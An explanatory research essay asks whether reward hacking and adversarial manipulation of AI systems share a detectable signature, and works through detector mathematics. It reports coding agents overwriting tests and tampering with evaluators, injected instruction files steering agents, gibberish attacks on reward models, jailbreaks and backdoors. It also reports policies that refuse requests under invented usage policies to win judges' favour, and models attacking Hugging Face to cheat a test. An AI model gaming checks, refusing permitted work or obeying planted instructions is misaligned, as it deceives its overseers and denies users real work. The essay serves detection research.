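# Whether reward hacking and adversarial manipulation share a detectable signature

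## Reward hacking, adversarial manipulation and what counts as a signature

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on a measure of success without achieving what its designers wanted. Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate attempt by an outside party to make such a system fail, through its inputs, its training data or the program that scores it. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes failures that come from design flaws without an attacker, and the usual definitions of reward hacking do not involve an attacker. But the damage can look the same, and people monitoring a deployed system would rather run one detector than two. A single detector is possible only if the two failures share a signature,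 meaning something measurable that changes in both but not when the system works normally.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses, an automatic process scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing responses or actions. The *true objective* is what the designers want from the policy. They usually can't measure it directly, so they measure a *proxy*, a score that stands in for it. The *evaluator* computes that score. It may be a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to score responses, a language model acting as a judge, or a *verifier*, which is an automatic check such as a set of unit tests.

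Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the distance between the two scores as a proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r^{\star}$ the true objective and $\tilde{r}$ the proxy. A strongly negative $\Delta$ means that the evaluator overrates the response. In reward hacking, optimisation keeps moving the policy towards such responses, often after a period of real improvement. Training past the point where further gains in the proxy lower the true objective is *reward over-optimisation*, one of the ways reward hacking arises. Detection would be trivial if anyone could compute $\Delta$, but nobody can measure $r^{\star}$, so detectors have to work from indirect evidence. A better proxy doesn't remove the problem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites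 a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant.

### One coding agent, two failures

For example, a coding agent, which is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files and run commands, might be asked to fix a bug. The true objective is working code, the proxy is the share of unit tests that pass, and the evaluator is the verifier that runs the tests.

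In version one, the agent happens to overwrite the test file during training with tests that always pass. It gets full marks, so the training algorithm makes that action more likely, and after enough rounds the agent does it routinely, though nobody wanted it to. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark that measures two forms of such behaviour: evaluator tampering, where the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score, and train/test leakage, where it accesses held-out data or labels during training.

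There is some evidence that training encourages reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant of it with further reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only one model family on one benchmark, so it's suggestive at best. Telling a model not to hack may do little to stop it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to reward hack.

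In version two, training went well and left the agent with no habit of altering tests. But someone has planted a line in one of the project's files telling any AI assistant to replace the test file, and the agent complies. This is called *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through material it reads while working for somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

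Coding agents load instruction files from the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session, which gives an attacker a natural place to plant malicious instructions. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agent configurations complete the same tasks with and without a malicious instruction file, and tests check the resulting code for function and security. The attacker in this experiment wants vulnerable code and doesn't need to change the tests, because a patch can pass every test and still be vulnerable.

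Versions one and two have the same overwritten tests and the same perfect score, so someone who looked only at the test file and the score could not tell them apart. The difference in the project itself is the planted line, which is in another file.

### Where an outsider can get in

In version two, the adversary acts through run-time input, the most obvious route. In the training-driven counterpart, a deployed agent receives an innocent but incomplete request. Belenky and colleagues call this reward hacking in "userspace". The task description leaves out part of what the user wants, and the agent takes the easiest plan that satisfies its literal wording. For example, a user who types "make the tests pass" may get passing tests but not working code.

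Attackers can also manipulate a model through its training data. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples where developers will collect them, such as on public web pages. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of this, the planted examples tie some behaviour to a trigger that the attacker can use later. Something similar can happen without an attacker. Rogero recounts a study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia, the models had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and the hospital in effect became a trigger. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

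An outsider can also attack the evaluator. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) attacks reward models with text that isn't language, and cites earlier work in which empty characters or malformed tokens fooled model-based verifiers. In training, an OpenAI reward model for a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. By OpenAI's account, as Rogero relates it, the policies trained on that reward learned to mention them, and their outputs were then used to train later models. In both cases the evaluator overrates a text, but the texts have little in common. According to the gibberish paper, reward hacking mostly stays within readable language, so a detector for non-language would catch the gibberish attack but miss the goblin outputs.

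### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can select only on a metric $M$. For the coding agent, the regulator is the developer, $G$ is working code and $M$ is the test score.

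*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. The metric is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting for high $M$ also selects for high noise. If the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a response with $M = 4$ has an expected $G$ of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, which gets the team decent players but not the best ones.

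In *extremal* Goodhart, the relation between metric and goal holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. For a reward model, responses outside the ordinary range are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike its training data. According to Wang and colleagues, much reward hacking involves such responses, because strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered.

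*Causal* Goodhart occurs when changing something correlated with the goal doesn't change the goal itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers of the same quality. In the crudest form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets $M$ directly, as a teacher does by altering grades. Overwriting the tests is also metric manipulation.

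*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, and it takes two forms. In the first, an agent may exploit the regulator's selection from outside. In the simplest model, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is the part of the score unrelated to the regulator's goal $G_R$. The agent selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, so outcomes that serve its own goal $G_A$ tend to have a high $X$, and the regulator then selects them because they score well. The second form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Here the regulator adds its metric to the agent's goal, changing it from $G_A$ to $G_A + M_R$, and the agent finds a way to raise $M_R$ that the regulator had not considered.

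These labels only partly match the two failures. The regressional and extremal kinds describe what ordinary training does to a proxy, but an attacker can also cause an extremal failure on purpose, and gibberish aimed at a reward model looks like an example. Version one, which involves no outsider, is a cobra effect because the developers put the test score into the agent's goal and the agent manipulated the metric. It therefore counts as adversarial Goodhart, with a causal mechanism. Version two fits less well. The planted line does lead to metric manipulation, but a planted line that made the agent email out a password would involve no proxy, so it would not be a Goodhart failure of any kind.

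The 2022 scaling paper defined adversarial Goodhart as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, and reasonably set it aside because models at the time were too weak to do it. METR has since observed models modifying tests and scoring code to get a higher score, according to a November 2025 NIST page on cheating in evaluations.

### Signature, cause and intent

A *signature* is a measurable quantity whose values differ between a failure and normal behaviour, such as a number read from a model's internal activations, a feature of its written reasoning or an entry in a log of file changes. It is distinct from what led to the failure, which was a flawed reward in version one and a planted file in version two. It is also distinct from the model's intent. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the intent of the people who designed the evaluation, whether or not the model understood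 that it was breaking the rules.

A *shared signature* is one quantity that separates both reward hacking and adversarial manipulation from normal behaviour, so that a detector fitted to one also catches the other. A *union detector*, which is trained on examples of both failures, does not need such a quantity. It might catch both versions of the coding example through two unrelated clues, by flagging a run if the agent changed a test file or if the project contains instructions addressed to AI assistants.

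The record of changes to test files detects one particular outcome, which the two versions share only because the example gave it to both, so it is not a shared signature by itself. It is easy to obtain, since Atinafu and Cohen already track patches and file access in their benchmark. But it would also pick up harmless runs, because developers often ask agents to update tests, and it would miss the malicious instruction file that leads to vulnerable code, because that attack would not change the tests.

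### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of ten runs a suspicion score. Five runs are bad, with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. Five are normal, with scores of 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If the detector flags everything above 0.50, it catches four of the five bad runs, a *true-positive rate* of 80%, and wrongly flags one of the five normal runs, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 removes the false alarm but misses another bad run, so the true-positive rate falls to 60%.

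*AUROC*, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random normal one. The ten runs make 25 such pairs. The bad runs at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 each score above all five normal runs, the one at 0.60 scores above four, and the one at 0.30 scores above three. The bad run therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A quantity with an AUROC of 0.95 on hacked runs and 0.5 on injected ones is a signature of hacking only.

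Detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of hacks at the same false-positive rate. Belenky and colleagues compared a small trained detector with GPT-5.4 as judge on the same 442 agent runs. The small detector had an AUROC of 0.965 and the judge 0.951, but at a false-positive rate of 5% the small detector caught 91% of the hacks and the judge 71%. The choice of normal cases also affects the results. When the researchers added runs in which the agent had been told to hack and didn't, the small detector's AUROC fell to 0.947 and the share of hacks it caught fell to 83%. Even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when hacks are rare. In 10,000 runs with 100 hacks, the small detector would catch about 91 hacks and raise 495 false alarms.

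### Cases that blur the line

Some failures start with an outside attacker but develop through training. If an attacker adds corrupted preferences to a reward model's training data, ordinary training will exploit the damaged reward model without further help from the attacker. Reward hackers can also be the outside attackers on another party's system, as when OpenAI's models attacked the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

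Research data can also mix the two. The hacks in Terminal-Wrench, the collection behind the detector figures above, came from agents that were prompted to hack. Although these hacks are labeled as reward hacking, their immediate cause is an instruction, as in version two.

The hardest case to classify comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge in place of the true objective, trained smaller judges on its ratings, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Judges that scored immediately led to familiar over-optimisation, in which the training judge's scores rose while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard scores also rose, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found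 that the policy was refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. A policy built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B won around 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini-2.0-flash there. Comparing the proxy with a stronger judge, a common check for over-optimisation, would not have revealed the problem. This is reward hacking by the definitions above, because no outsider took part. But a person who wrote the same refusal by hand to cheat the benchmark would be committing adversarial manipulation, and no detector that reads only the text could distinguish the two cases.

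## How training and an outside attacker search for the same flaws

Training produced the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1, but a person trying to beat the benchmark could have found them by trial and error. On one view, we should expect this because an evaluator overrates certain responses whether or not anyone has found them. A training algorithm reaches these responses by moving the policy towards whatever scores well, while an attacker searches for them deliberately. Both end at a response $y$ for which the proxy $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ is high and the true objective $r^{\star}(x,y)$ is low.

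Training may find the same flaws as an attacker, even though attackers often want the bad outcome and a training algorithm has no information about $r^{\star}$. Once a policy can no longer raise its score by giving better responses, the responses that score higher still are mostly overrated ones. If so, a detector that recognised overrated responses would work whether training or an attacker had found them, which would strongly support the idea of a shared signature.

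### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of how the true objective changes as a policy's proxy score rises. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy while recording the gold score.

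They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy's parameters change at every step. To compare the two, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised output probabilities have moved from the original ones. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score relative to its starting value followed

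$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

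For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It would take about 200 billion to lose all the improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

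The reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the formula had half the fitting error of a simple quadratic. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped and that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. But they found no clean law, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

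Several of the 2022 results favour the one-process view. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, but larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. This suggests that the flaws belong to the evaluator and that the choice of policy matters less, although the comparison covers only two policy sizes. An attacker who can see the scores could also do something close to best-of-n, sampling many responses and keeping the one that fools the evaluator, without training anything. The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score than when it was plotted against KL divergence.

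Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, so something else must have made it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs on responses unlike the proxy's training data. An attacker would probably search among those responses too.

### Reinforcement learning as the attacker

Some researchers now use reinforcement learning to attack evaluators, which makes the comparison with ordinary training unusually direct. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the attacker is a language model trained only on the scores of the reward model it attacks. The main difference from ordinary training is that a fixed substitution turns each response into non-language before the reward model scores it. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

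Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They tested two versions of the substitution on 100 prompts, with eight responses to each.

| Text given to the reward model | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Optimised gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% |
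| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |

The random tokens are the important control because they are at least as far from normal language as the optimised text, yet the reward model scored them very low. Being out of distribution is therefore not enough to earn a high score, and the attacker needed the reward model's feedback to find the few kinds of gibberish that earn one. A detector for unfamiliar text would also flag the random tokens, even though they don't fool this reward model. The outcome also depends heavily on which text a search can reach. Ordinary training starts from a policy that writes readable text, so it may never come near the regions this attacker reached.

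Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, restricted their attacker to normal language model output and changed its objective instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores as low as possible. They use the second model to make it likely that the response is actually bad, since models trained with different random seeds should make different mistakes.

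In a test with a gold reward model, the researchers counted an attack as a strict success if the target model scored the response above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all of the test prompts. Ordinary over-optimisation, run for three times as many steps as gave the best policy, succeeded on 1.3%, and on 7.6% under a looser criterion that only required the two models to rank a pair of responses differently. Adv-RM had four attempts at each prompt, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Although both policies were trained by reinforcement learning against the same kind of evaluator, the over-optimised one seldom produced the very poor responses that the attacker found on every prompt.

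This result is evidence against treating the two as one process, but the researchers' next experiment points the other way. They added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary response, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Ordinary training against the repaired reward models could then run for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking. Fixing the flaws the attacker found had delayed reward hacking in training, which is probably the best evidence that those flaws overlap with the ones training exploits.

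It isn't conclusive, though. Every added pair labeled a response from the initial policy as better than one from the attacker, so the reward model may have learned to give lower scores to any text unlike the initial policy's. That would slow reward hacking even if the attacker and the training run had exploited different weaknesses. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether the repaired model still overrates the particular responses that earlier training runs had exploited.

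The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time on each of three much larger reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Among the attacker's responses, greater disagreement between two reward models went with lower quality (a correlation of −0.70), but among ordinary responses there was almost no relationship (−0.05).

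### When the two searches disagree

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Reward Under Attack*. They tested process reward models, which score each step of reasoning and not just the final answer, under three levels of pressure. First, they had GPT-4o alter solutions or questions in set ways, such as rephrasing a step or inserting a false assumption. Second, they searched, as an attacker might, for short strings of tokens that would raise the score of a wrong solution. Third, they used ordinary training, with the process reward model as the policy's only source of reward.

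Without optimisation, the models looked fairly sound. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness usually moved its score by less than 0.1. The models were less consistent at catching broken logic, and the two tested missed different kinds of error.

The small model Skywork-1.5B failed under both of the other levels of pressure. A 100-token string raised the mean score of eight wrong solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and that of eight unseen wrong solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings consisted largely of formatting and connectives such as "Therefore". When the researchers trained a policy against the model on competition mathematics problems, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%.

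To find out what the policy had learned, they took its solutions to a different set of problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. On these problems, the untrained policy averaged 0.246 and the trained one 0.641, but rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy during training was so low that this part can't have reflected much correct reasoning either. Still, both searches seem to have revealed that this evaluator rewards text that sounds like mathematics.

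Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B behaved quite differently. The token search never succeeded against it. The best score with 100 added tokens was 0.437, lower than the 0.658 that the same solutions earned with nothing added. But training a policy against it raised the reward to 1.0 within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy learned to answer every problem with the single line "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That line contains no mistake, and the reward model was designed to find the first mistake in a solution.

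So an evaluator can pass an adversarial test and still fail when a policy is trained against it. This may be due more to the rules of the two searches than to who ran them. The token search had to raise the score of a solution that already contained an error, and a few extra tokens could do little because Qwen's overall score is the score of the worst step. The policy could write anything, including text with no substance, and an attacker with the same freedom could have submitted the stock sentence. Each token experiment used only eight solutions, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the policy's collapse is clear.

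### Jailbreaks as misspecified reward

Unlike the attacks so far, which all targeted the evaluator, a *jailbreak* targets the policy. A user's prompt gets the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. No reward model needs to be running, so it is less obvious that the attacker is exploiting a flawed proxy. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* that the attacker is still doing so, and that the flaw is in the reward the policy absorbed during training.

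Their argument starts from a standard result. Suppose training maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before training (this $\beta$ is a penalty weight, unrelated to the one in the over-optimisation curves). The best possible policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

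where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Run backwards, the formula recovers a reward from a trained model. Up to scale and a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which Xie and colleagues call the *implicit reward*. It is high for responses that training made more likely.

Let $\hat{r}(x,y)$ be the implicit reward. Their measure, ReGap, is its value for a harmless response $y^+$ minus its value for a harmful response $y^-$:

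$$\text{ReGap} = \hat{r}(x,y^+) - \hat{r}(x,y^-)$$

For example, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a refusal and 0.10 to a harmful answer, and training changes these to 0.50 and 0.001. The refusal becomes 25 times as likely and the harmful answer one hundredth as likely, so ReGap is $\log 2500$, or about 7.8. Now suppose an attacker adds text to the prompt that leaves the reference probabilities the same, but the trained model assigns 0.03 to the refusal and 0.20 to the harmful answer. ReGap is then $\log 0.75$, or about −0.3, which means the implicit reward is now higher for the harmful answer.

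Xie and colleagues first tried the measure on five models with backdoors that set off harmful behaviour. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts with no trigger, about 40% with triggers belonging to the other models, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test used harmful responses that the model had produced with that trigger present, so they were almost bound to be likely when it was there. If someone used a negative ReGap as an alarm, the first two figures would be false-positive rates.

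ReGap separated adversarial prompts that worked on the model Vicuna-13b from ones that failed with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.82 for the usual measure, which is based only on how likely the harmful response is. ReGap is therefore a good guide to whether an attack has succeeded, but this result doesn't show how well it would separate attacks from ordinary requests, which is what a monitor needs to do. On the more resistant Llama2-7b-chat, ReGap stayed positive for every adversarial prompt, even though 4.8% of first attempts on the test set succeeded. An alarm triggered by ReGap falling below zero would apparently have missed them.

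This puts jailbreaks and reward hacking into the same notation, but part of the connection is true by definition, which weakens the support it gives the one-process view. Any fine-tuned model has an implicit reward, even if its training never involved a reward model, and a prompt that makes a harmful answer more likely will tend to raise that answer's implicit reward. The reward model used in training, if there was one, might still give the harmful answer a very low score. In that case the reward model's score would be correct, and the policy failed to generalize to an unusual prompt. One could test this by scoring jailbroken exchanges with the original reward model.

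### One success or a changed policy

An attacker who wants one forbidden answer or one fraudulent benchmark entry can stop after finding one input that works, regardless of how the model behaves otherwise. Training adjusts the whole distribution of responses, and a flaw affects it only if the policy encounters the flaw often enough for the reward to reinforce exploiting it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when that happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a policy trained against a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. They sort responses into correct ones $G$, hacks $H$ (incorrect responses that the verifier accepts) and rejected ones $N$. The policy produces these with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. Total acceptance is $p = p_G + p_H$, and the *hacked share* is $q = p_H/p$. The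 reward depends only on $p$, not on how $p$ divides between correct responses and hacks.

For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Let $u = \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G$ and $v = \bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N$. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, then by their Proposition 3.2 the hacked share is growing exactly when

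$$u^{\top}v + q\,\lVert u \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term, leakage, is positive when adjustments that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. When leakage is negative, it holds the hacks back. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. A larger share strengthens the hack bias, other things being equal, and because the policy generates its own training samples, this helps the share grow further.

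The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, one of each kind. Each response has an adjustable number (a logit), and a softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. The leakage is then always −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so hacks gain share exactly when $2q - 1 > 0$, which means they are already more common than correct responses.

Suppose the policy starts with 20% correct responses, 30% hacks and 50% rejected ones. The reward gradient for the three logits is $(p_G(1-p),\; p_H(1-p),\; -p(1-p))$, or $(0.10, 0.15, -0.25)$. Training pushes both accepted responses up, but it pushes the hack up harder because the policy produces it more often. Following the gradient from there gives these values:

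| Accepted | Correct | Hacks | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 60% |
| 85.2% | 28.1% | 57.1% | 67% |
| 94.5% | 25.8% | 68.7% | 73% |
| 98.7% | 18.5% | 80.2% | 81% |

Acceptance rises throughout. Correctness improves at first, peaks at about 28% and then falls, eventually towards zero, so even this tiny model produces an over-optimisation curve. If the policy starts with 30% correct responses and 20% hacks instead, the two columns swap. By the time acceptance reaches 98.7%, 80.2% of responses are correct and the hacks are disappearing, even though the verifier has the same flaw.

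The two starting points are equally good for an attacker, since the verifier accepts the hack in both. Training and an attacker differ more when the flaw is rare. If the policy produces a hack once in 10,000 responses and a correct response 30% of the time, training in this example all but eliminates the hack. An attacker who draws 10,000 samples from the untrained policy has a 63% chance of seeing the hack at least once, and can then use it if they can recognise it. An attacker can therefore use flaws that training would never have amplified.

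In realistic models, responses share parameters, so the tipping point need not be at one half. Moya and colleagues ran small simulated decision problems, varying the initial hacked share. When it started at 10%, correctness rose with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. The researchers had put a copyable wrong answer in every prompt and included hacks in the model's earlier training, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a known hack, not how a policy discovers one. Their condition describes only the policy's current state and assumes a verifier that never changes. They also prove that the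 verifier's feedback alone can't, in general, reveal hacking.

Outside attackers can have this feedback loop too. The attackers in the gibberish and Adv-RM studies were also policies learning from their own samples, and presumably the same dynamics governed what they found. But that training changed the attacker's policy and left the reward model under attack unchanged. A jailbreak doesn't change the target's parameters either, and the model behaves as before on every other prompt.

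This limits what an observer could measure in both cases. An over-optimised policy has drifted from its initial version, and comparing the two on ordinary prompts may reveal the drift. After a jailbreak, the same comparison shows a KL divergence of zero. KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warned that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour.

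## What a common signal would have to satisfy

KL divergence from the initial policy can't be a shared signature, because a jailbreak doesn't change the policy and so leaves the divergence at zero. Another quantity may hardly differ between bad and normal cases, so no detector built on it can work. Or it may differ clearly in both reward hacking and adversarial manipulation, but a detector built on it for one may still not work for the other.

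### The separation bound

Suppose a monitor records certain observations of each run, such as a log of file changes. Let $P_{\text{norm}}$ be the probability distribution of these observations in normal runs and $P_{\text{bad}}$ their distribution in bad runs. A detector amounts to a set $A$ of observations that raise the alarm. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is $P_{\text{bad}}(A)$ and its false-positive rate (FPR) is $P_{\text{norm}}(A)$, so

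$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = P_{\text{bad}}(A) - P_{\text{norm}}(A) \;\le\; \sup_{B}\,\lvert P_{\text{bad}}(B) - P_{\text{norm}}(B)\rvert$$

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't help, because a random detector only averages over several sets $A$.

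Suppose a monitor records only whether the agent changed a test file, and that this happens in 20% of normal runs, 90% of hacked runs and 30% of runs with an injected instruction. The distance from normal is 0.7 for the hacked runs and 0.1 for the injected ones. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% could then catch at most 15% of the injected runs. A distance of $\delta$ also limits AUROC to at most $1 - (1-\delta)^2/2$, which is about 0.96 for the hacked runs and 0.60 for the injected ones.

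The bound also means that a detector's performance sets a minimum for the distance. Belenky and colleagues' small detector caught 91% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, which implies a distance of at least about 0.86 in their test, sampling error aside. GPT-5.4's result on the same runs would have established a minimum of only 0.66. A poor result may therefore reflect a poor detector rather than a lack of separation. But further processing of the observations can never increase the distance, so a better algorithm can't make up for information the monitor didn't record.

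A shared signature must differ greatly from its normal value in both failures, and in the same direction. Suppose hacked responses are much longer than normal ones and manipulated responses are much shorter. A detector that learned from hacked responses to flag long text would then rank manipulated responses as less suspicious than normal ones.

### Shared signature or union detector

A slightly larger example shows the difference between a shared signature and a union detector. Suppose that, for each run of the coding agent, the monitor measures how heavily the agent edited the tests ($a$) and how much of the text it read looks like instructions to an AI assistant ($b$). In normal runs, $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Reward hacking changes only the mean of $a$, raising it to 3, and manipulation changes only the mean of $b$, also raising it to 3.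 On a graph of $a$ against $b$, the two failures shift the mean in perpendicular directions.

A detector fitted to hacking uses only $a$. The difference between $a$ in a random hacked run and $a$ in a random normal run has mean 3 and variance 2, so the detector's AUROC on hacking is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal CDF. Its AUROC on manipulation is exactly 0.5, because $a$ has the same distribution in manipulated runs as in normal runs.

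A linear detector fitted equally to both failures uses $a + b$. Either failure raises this sum by 3, but the sum contains the noise of both measurements, so the difference between the sums for a bad run and a normal run has variance 4. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(3/2) \approx 0.93$ for each failure. A nonlinear detector that uses the larger of $a$ and $b$ has a higher AUROC.

| Detector | AUROC on hacking | AUROC on manipulation |
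|---|---|---|
| $a$ (fitted to hacking) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| $b$ (fitted to manipulation) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| $a + b$ (fitted to both) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Larger of $a$ and $b$ | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The failures in this example have nothing in common, yet a union detector, trained on both, catches them almost as well as two specialised detectors. Its high score is therefore no evidence of a shared signature. The single quantity $a + b$ does separate both failures from normal behaviour, but nobody could have found it from examples of hacking alone, and it would not help detect a third failure that changed a different measurement.

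If the two shifts have length 3 and an angle $\theta$ between them, a detector fitted to one has an AUROC of $\Phi(3\cos\theta/\sqrt{2})$ on the other. At 60 degrees this is 0.86. At 120 degrees it is 0.14, which is worse than guessing, because the second failure partly reverses the change the detector was fitted to.

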